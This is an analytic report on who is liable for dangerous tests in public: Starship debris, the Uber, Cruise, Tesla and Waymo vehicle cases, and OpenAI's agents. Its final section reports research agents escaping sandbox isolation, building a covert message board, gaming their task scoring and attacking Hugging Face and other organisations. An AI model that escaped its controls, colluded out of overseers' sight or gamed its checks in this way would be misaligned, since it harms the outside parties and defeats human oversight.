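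The delay was the more serious failure. A rocket travelling at 2,000 kilometres an hour covers more than 30 kilometres in a minute, so a slow destruct system can let it leave the cleared area. The regulations require operators to allow for such delays when deciding where a flight must end. An unexpected delay of that length casts doubt on the analysis behind the approval.

SpaceX knew that the launch could damage the pad. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said afterwards that the company had already started building a water-cooled steel plate to protect it, but had wrongly concluded from a test firing that the concrete would survive one launch. Flying before the plate was ready looks more like negligence than recklessness, because SpaceX had evidence, though misleading, that the concrete would hold, and it had kept people away.

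The licence covered only one launch. To fly again, SpaceX had to show that it had carried out the 63 corrective actions listed by the FAA (2023), which included building a stronger pad and testing the destruct system further. SpaceX lost both stages again on the second flight that November, but this time the destruct system promptly destroyed the upper stage.

### Debris over the Caribbean

On 16 January 2025, Starship's upper stage exploded over the Caribbean during the rocket's seventh flight. The FAA had drawn up no-fly zones in case of an accident but activated them only after the explosion. At least 11 planes were inside the zones, according to an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, and they took up to 15 minutes to get out. Others circled while the airspace stayed closed for about 86 minutes. An Iberia flight from Madrid with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel, declared an emergency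 and crossed the zone to reach Puerto Rico.

Iberia said the debris had already fallen by then. To Vima reported that, according to FAA records reviewed by the *Wall Street Journal*, debris fell for roughly 50 minutes, which is consistent with Iberia's account. But a SpaceX executive, Shana Diez, told a conference that it had taken "hours" for all the debris to reach the ground. Pieces landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car. No aircraft was hit, but Aaron Boley, who studies the danger of space debris to aviation, told ProPublica that as little as 300 grams of debris could destroy one.

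The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to suspend the tests until SpaceX had found and corrected the cause of the explosion. The FAA cleared the eighth flight while the investigation was open, because the systems that protect the public, including the destruct system, had worked. On 6 March the upper stage exploded again. This time pilots had received a map of the possible debris zones before launch, but at least five planes were in those zones.

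In May the British government asked for a different route or other precautions to protect its Caribbean territories. The FAA kept the same general route for the ninth flight but closed 1,600 nautical miles of airspace in advance and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. SpaceX lost both stages, and the FAA said no debris fell outside the closed area.

### What the limits left out

ProPublica concluded that the FAA had accepted a danger to airline passengers by letting SpaceX test over busy airspace. Kelvin Coleman, who then ran the agency's commercial space office, said the risk was "within the acceptable limits of our regulations". Both could be right, because the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties excludes people in aircraft. A separate rule requires the operator to establish hazard areas so that dangerous debris has no more than a 1-in-a-million chance of hitting a plane.

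Neither figure includes the danger that a plane avoiding debris will run out of fuel or collide with another plane doing the same. According to ProPublica, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a controller had to intervene to prevent a collision after one of the explosions. The critics are right on this point: the public carried an uncounted risk, and the people on these planes, unlike *Titan*'s passengers, had not signed a waiver.

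The charge is harder to judge for the debris itself. The FAA called a catastrophe "extremely improbable", but neither it nor SpaceX has published data showing where the debris fell. For *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted copy of SpaceX's report on the January explosion. SpaceX had used tourists' videos, some from cruise ships, to help count and track the pieces. This was sensible, but it suggests that the company's own tracking was incomplete. A numerical limit protects the public less when nobody outside the company and the government can check the calculation.

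Closing the airspace beforehand was an obvious precaution, but the FAA expected the closure in May to affect at least 175 flights. If each disruption costs $10,000, the closure costs $1.75 million. A crash that killed 200 people, at $10 million each, would be a $2 billion loss. On those invented figures, Hand's formula requires the closure only if the chance of the crash it prevents is above about 1 in 1,100. The FAA's limit of 1 in a million is far stricter. If the chance of a strike was higher than the FAA thought, leaving the airspace open could therefore make economic sense and still break the spirit of the agency's own rule.

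SpaceX says it learns from each failure and is "committed to responsibly using airspace". Musk captioned a video of the January debris "Entertainment is guaranteed!", but like the BP engineer's "who cares" email, the caption is evidence only of attitude. The company had a licence, a working destruct system and a regulator that knew about the danger, so it would be hard to show that SpaceX was reckless. The March flight is still difficult to defend, because the same stage had exploded over the same region seven weeks earlier and SpaceX and the FAA could already have taken the precautions they took in May.

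The FAA could also have suspended the licence to protect public safety, but never did. Congress has told the agency to both promote and regulate commercial spaceflight, which the pilots' association calls "a direct conflict of interest". In January 2026 the FAA issued its first safety alert to airlines about rocket debris, warning that launches could "significantly reduce safety".

### Is licensing too slow?

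SpaceX complained in 2024 that government paperwork for a launch took longer than designing and building the rocket. Starship's fifth flight was then waiting for approval, partly because of environmental reviews. The complaint has some merit, because a rocket produces no flight data while it waits. The flight took place that October, and the launch tower caught a returning booster for the first time.

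But the regulator caused only part of the delay, and the waits were not long for a rocket that had just failed. After the first flight, SpaceX took four months to finish its accident report, and the FAA closed the investigation 18 days later. In 2025 the FAA let SpaceX fly again seven weeks after an explosion that had forced planes across the Caribbean to change course. In May 2026 a booster failed on its way back, and the FAA grounded Starship until it closed its review on 13 July, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reported.

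Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, although an engine shut down early. On the next flight, on 13 November, SpaceX abandoned a planned booster catch and sent the booster into the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage would return to the Texas launch site only if controllers found its critical systems healthy. The tower caught it the next day (Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026)). This progress supports the claim that SpaceX learned from its failures, but it does not show that SpaceX needed to endanger airliners in early 2025, since it could have collected the same data under closed airspace.

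The government now wants to license launches faster. In October the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* proposed changes including electronic applications and a single submission in place of three safety analyses. These changes could save time without increasing the danger. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes three further proposals, made on 9 November with comments due a month later. One would let operators turn off the ability to abort a flight during some phases and turn it back on later.

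Another would settle how to calculate expected casualties when a rocket goes off course. Some applicants had calculated separate figures for flights that the destruct system ends and flights that stray beyond the limits of a useful mission. The FAA wants one average, which may not exceed 0.01. Suppose the system stops 99 of 100 stray rockets, with 0.001 expected casualties each, and the one it misses has 0.5. The average is about 0.006, which passes, although the figure for the missed rocket is 50 times the limit. The average is a reasonable measure if the system works 99 times in 100, but the April 2023 flight is a reason to check that carefully.

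The number of launches may matter more than any of these changes. The FAA raised SpaceX's annual limit at Boca Chica from five launches to 25 in May 2025, and the company now wants 456, according to *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* (Wall, 2026). The American risk limits apply to each launch separately, and the rule does not require anyone to add up the risk across launches. If every launch carried the maximum permitted risk, 25 launches a year would cause one casualty every 400 years on average, and 456 would cause one about every 22 years. A neighbour exposed to the maximum individual risk at all 456 launches would have about a 1-in-2,200 chance of death or serious injury each year. Britain treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable. The real risk per launch may be far below the American limit.

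Environmental review does look at the programme as a whole. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) covers the proposed increase in launches and the resulting airspace closures. But the FAA has also proposed letting officials waive requirements of 13 federal laws for launches, including the one that requires such reviews. The administration says "red tape" is holding the country back in a new space race (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, objects that these reviews are how people find out what launches do. Her objection is strongest for a proposed increase from 25 launches a year to 456, because a waiver could remove the main occasion when officials must consider all those launches together.

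## Automated cars: testing on roads shared with the public

A company developing self-driving cars for cities eventually has to test them among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who have not agreed to take part, whereas SpaceX can send most of the danger of a test out to sea. The hoped-for benefit is a large reduction in road deaths. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB said 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018 and linked the large majority of those deaths to human error. Companies can limit the danger of testing by starting on closed tracks, keeping a trained driver behind the wheel and adding harder roads gradually. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo took these precautions to very different degrees.

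### Uber's only safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and brake if the software failed.

Bus & Motorcoach News reported from the investigators' presentation that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking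 to prevent braking for false alarms, and by the time the pause ended it was too late to avoid her.

Volvo had fitted the car with an emergency braking system. Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's own computer was driving, because the two might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

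Uber had sensible reasons for both choices, since a car can be dangerous if two computers send it conflicting commands or if it brakes hard for a plastic bag. But these choices left the human driver as the only protection against software mistakes, and Uber had weakened that protection too by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, a problem known as automation complacency. A second person in the car or regular checks of the video would have helped.

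NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Investigators also criticised Arizona's light supervision of testing. They recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, require a safety self-assessment from any company testing automated cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020) quoted this recommendation in its reply.

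Five days before the crash that killed Herzberg, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving group, warned executives by email that the cars were routinely getting into accidents. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber could therefore have taken these precautions earlier, although it had a much stronger reason to take them after the crash.

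### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced in a short letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not explain why in it. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

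The case against Vasquez was much easier to prove than one against Uber. She had one duty, a video showed her neglecting it, and Herzberg died seconds later. Uber's failures were spread among engineers who chose the one-second pause, managers who removed the second crew member and executives who had not appointed anyone to run safety. Each could say that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash. Criminal liability generally depends on finding a person whose own conduct deviated grossly from proper care, and there may be no such person if a company divides its decisions among enough people.

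The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a system he or she barely controlled. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could have stopped the car and had accepted a job that required her to be ready to. But punishing her did little to prevent similar crashes. If a company gives a hundred people a dull task at which some will certainly fail, it is in the best position to plan for those failures.

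### Cruise: the crash and the report of the crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

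An alert human driver might also have hit the woman, but would probably not have driven on with her under the car. Cruise's car did so because of a software fault, and the company recalled 950 cars to correct it. If Cruise had described the dragging accurately, regulators would have been investigating a serious accident that a human driver had started.

Cruise's employees knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day, but did not point it out. Lawyers the company later hired found that the employees had meant to rely on a video to show it, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented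 safety information. Cruise disputed the second ground, saying it had shown the full video.

Cruise's loss of its permit therefore cannot be attributed to its incomplete account alone, because the dragging was itself evidence that the cars were unsafe. But the DMV had let Cruise keep operating after the crash, and it acted once it had learned the rest of what happened from another source. Nobody charged Cruise with injuring the woman, and the criminal case concerned only its report. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record to impede NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted doing so in November 2024 and agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA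 $1.5 million over its reporting.

These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. The loss of trust did far more damage. Liedtke (2024) wrote that the collision had derailed General Motors' self-driving ambitions, and at the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

Regulators have good reason to treat a false report severely even when the accident was partly bad luck. They depend on the operator's cameras and data to oversee new technology, as the FAA does after a Starship explosion, and one omission makes every earlier reassurance doubtful. But the more severely officials punish an accident that a company reports honestly, the more the company has to gain by hiding the next one. The penalty for concealing an accident therefore needs to be clearly larger than the penalty for the accident itself, and fines of $500,000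 or $1.5 million do little to create that difference.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber and Cruise tested their cars themselves, while Tesla sold Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, to customers who had to supervise it. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in a Model S near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the Tahoe.

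Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), their two main criticisms of the design were that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. The system checked for a hand on the steering wheel but did not use a camera to watch the driver's eyes. The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked for the parked Tahoe.

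They said that the name "Autopilot" and statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had encouraged drivers to expect too much. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla always said the technology was no substitute for an attentive driver, but also made bold claims when describing it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. It said that he had not read its warnings and had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that none had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted. According to Tesla, one of those experts volunteered that he drove a Model S and considered it the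 best car he had ever owned. Tesla warned that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from offering safety features that embolden a few reckless drivers but protect many others.

This defence is persuasive about automatic braking but weaker about limiting where the system could be used. General Motors already sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and watched the driver with a camera, so both precautions were available, even if no single car had every precaution. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides. Without Autopilot, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road because he knew that he alone was steering, or he might have reached for the phone anyway.

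In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million. The company had settled many similar cases, or persuaded judges to dismiss them, before they reached a jury.

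### What a jury must find before it punishes

A plaintiff can win compensation for negligence by showing that the defendant's carelessness probably caused the loss. Each state sets its own test for punitive damages, and most require considerably worse conduct. A Florida jury can award them only on "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For punitive damages, the state defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to a conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives or safety. As under the rule that spared BP punitive damages, an employee's misconduct does not make the company liable for them unless managers took part in it or knowingly approved it, or the company was itself grossly negligent.

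The plaintiffs relied on how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to dozens of earlier accidents. Tesla replied that its engineers had foreseen inattention and misuse, studied them and improved the warnings. In 2016, for example, it had started to disable Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. This evidence shows that Tesla was not indifferent, but also that it knew drivers were looking away and still let them use the system on roads with cross traffic.

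Tesla's best legal argument rested on *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeal court's decision about another fatal Autopilot crash. The court did not let the plaintiff seek punitive damages, because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the Benavides trial, had decided before the trial that *Banner* was different, because she thought its record lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and that other manufacturers had managed to avoid them. Tesla replied that the two records were nearly the same.

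Letting industry standards settle the question is risky when the industry is new and its leading company helps to set them. Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs had them, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. That case concerned negligence, however, and following common practice is a better excuse when the accusation is conscious disregard.

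Bloom excluded Tesla's handling of the crash data from the question of punishment, because nothing the company did after the crash could have caused it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she nevertheless sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had denied any cover-up. Separating the two issues is right in principle, but it is hard to believe that jurors who heard about the data ignored it.

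### How large the punishment may be

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, because a defendant is entitled to fair notice of how severe a punishment might be. The Supreme Court considers how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it overturned a $2 million award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount.

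Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap's effect depends on whether a court multiplies the plaintiffs' full compensatory damages or only the third that Tesla owes.

| Limit on punitive damages | Maximum | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the full losses | $387 million | $242.57 million (award unchanged) |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
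| Equal to Tesla's share, its reading of the Constitution | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |

Even the smallest of these amounts is more than the $60 million settlement, unless a court also cuts the compensation. Using Tesla's share seems fairer, because using the full figure would punish the company partly for harm the jury attributed to McGee.

Economists often defend punitive damages by arguing that many victims never recover anything. If a company pays for only one in five of the injuries it wrongfully causes, it must pay five times the loss in that case to bear the full cost of its conduct. The Supreme Court has made it harder to award damages on this basis by forbidding juries to punish a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Juries may still consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The same rule would complicate proposals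 to use punitive damages against AI developers for catastrophic risks.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. That concern is reasonable when an honest design choice turns out badly, but it has less force when a company could have kept the feature and restricted where people used it.

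### Waymo's staged expansion

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has expanded much more gradually. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and started offering freeway rides to the public only in 2025. It now operates in 15 cities. Each stage exposes relatively few people to the remaining faults and gives the company data before it moves to harder conditions.

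By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of about 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury, roughly 180 instead of 1,020, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

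Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same cities, and Waymo adjusts them for the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for crashes causing any injury, because national research suggests that 32 per cent of them are never reported to police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, which probably makes the comparison slightly less favourable to its cars.

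These results are impressive, and other researchers can check them against published data. But Waymo chose the method, and the correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not fit each city. Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. The distance driven is also still too short to say much about deaths alone, because at the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected. Most importantly, the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has recently had some of its worst trouble.

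In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in California. The company halted freeway rides there and recalled thousands of cars in June, after several had passed ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It later resumed the rides. On 5 November three cars entered another closed construction area, near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations an "imminent hazard" to the public (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)).

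Waymo answered that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped its freeway rides in every other market without being ordered to. At the end of the month, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

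Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. In Atlanta and Austin, they drove past stopped buses with flashing lights, and Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was installed, though Waymo's recall filing had reported no collisions.

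### Can a safer car still be deployed recklessly?

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious crashes over some distance and an automated fleet causes only 20, ten of them because the cars mishandle stopped school buses. The company knows about this fault and, until it has a reliable fix, could keep the cars off school bus routes at school times for very little money. If it carries on as before, the fleet still causes 80 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would, but ten of its crashes come from a fault the company knew about, and it could easily have prevented them. A jury could call that reckless. As with the rocket engine fired beside open traffic, the company could have had the benefit without that danger, so the worse record of human drivers doesn't excuse it.

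Average harm matters much more when the proposed precaution is taking the cars off the road. By Waymo's figures, replacing 100 million of its city miles with human driving would add about 20 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A regulator that grounded the whole fleet over school buses might therefore cause more harm than it prevented. California avoided this by banning only freeway driving. Waymo has no published benchmark to show how the freeway ban affects safety, so for now it cannot use average harm to argue against that ban.

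A good average safety record also doesn't show who bears the remaining danger. Passengers choose a driverless taxi and benefit from it, but construction workers behind a row of cones depend on every driver understanding that the lane is closed, and most of them gain little if the taxi is unusually good at junctions.

Waymo's conduct so far does not look reckless. It introduced its service gradually, issued recalls and withdrew from freeways outside California. But each recall also documents that the company knew about the fault. After the June recall, it could reasonably believe that it had solved the construction-zone problem, if its tests supported that. It will need much stronger evidence before it tries again. The DMV has said that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

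## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on computers that it thought it had isolated from the internet. It never intended to test them on anyone outside the company, unlike Waymo, which has to test its cars among strangers because only real traffic shows how they cope with it.

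The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference matters because ignoring a danger may be reckless, while missing it is usually only negligent.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software without help. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In early July it started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents.

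OpenAI had deliberately left out several safeguards that protect its public products, including filters against dangerous hacking and a system that automatically reviews what agents do. Leaving out the filters was reasonable, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But that reason doesn't apply to the review system, since software could have monitored the agents and alerted staff without blocking anything. OpenAI has acknowledged that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

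That left isolation as the main protection. Most agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. However, they could fetch software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet, and they found ways to misuse it to get online and to communicate with one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for each other in the shared service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

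The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring software would check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an effort to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not make that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone. Some agents joined the attack even after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

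Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but cannot establish what anyone at the company knew.

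### Six weeks of warnings

Most of the public evidence about the warnings comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed instances of both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service and probed the internal network | Staff on call investigated an alert, found the message board and advised that the test need not stop |
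| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Nobody stopped the tests |

The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. News reports give different lengths for the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reconciles them by explaining that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

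KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its own network, where agents had by then taken control of a group of research computers. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and connected the two incidents after exchanging information with Hugging Face.

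California describes the discovery differently. It says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alarm started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both versions the attack had been over for about a week before OpenAI knew it was the source.

### More than 80 losses of control

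Other incidents soon came to light. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists several from the complaint, including intrusions at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites, and in June one breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

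California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and 700 agents that attack a company might each count as one incident. Eighty incidents may also be few compared with the number of agents OpenAI has tested, though a low rate would not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

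When each incident was discovered matters more than how many there were. OpenAI and outside organisations identified at least some of them only after the Hugging Face attack. If staff first found an incident in September by searching old logs, it is evidence that their monitoring was poor in June, but they could not have disregarded it as a warning then because they did not know about it.

### California's two claims

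California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. A state can ask a court to make the offender stop and repair the damage. Bonta argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk the next time agents escape.

Courts disagree about how far this old doctrine extends. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a ruling that paint companies had to pay to clean up lead paint in people's homes, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. The OpenAI case is closer to a traditional nuisance than either of these, because OpenAI ran the dangerous activity itself and the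 harm spread to other people's property.

But the state still has to show that the interference affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the known victims are particular organisations, many of which suffered little damage. OpenAI can also argue that the danger has passed, because it has shut down the research model and tightened its safeguards. Bonta's best reply is that OpenAI is still testing more capable models, and that he cannot judge the new safeguards without the records he says the company has withheld.

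His other claim relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure environments. He alleges that the company was meanwhile breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's report on the attack still has a section heading that says tests like ExploitGym took place "in a secure environment".

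This claim should be easier to prove because the state only has to show that the public was likely to be misled, not that anyone at OpenAI foresaw the attack or meant to deceive. A judge can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. OpenAI may argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to mislead anyone, so the outcome will depend partly on how specific its promises were.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. California's courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a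 penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations.

Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI was reckless, or even negligent in the usual sense. But the degree of fault could still raise OpenAI's penalty, because California judges must consider how wilful a violation was when they set the amount. Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT, by contrast, includes claims of negligence and gross negligence, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

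Suing the Foundation also tests the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025. The Foundation can block a release, but that power is little help when a model causes damage during testing and nobody plans to release it.

California gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI need not answer in court before mid-December 2026. The state makes much of its complaint on "information and belief", meaning it expects to prove the facts later.

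### Was the attack foreseeable?

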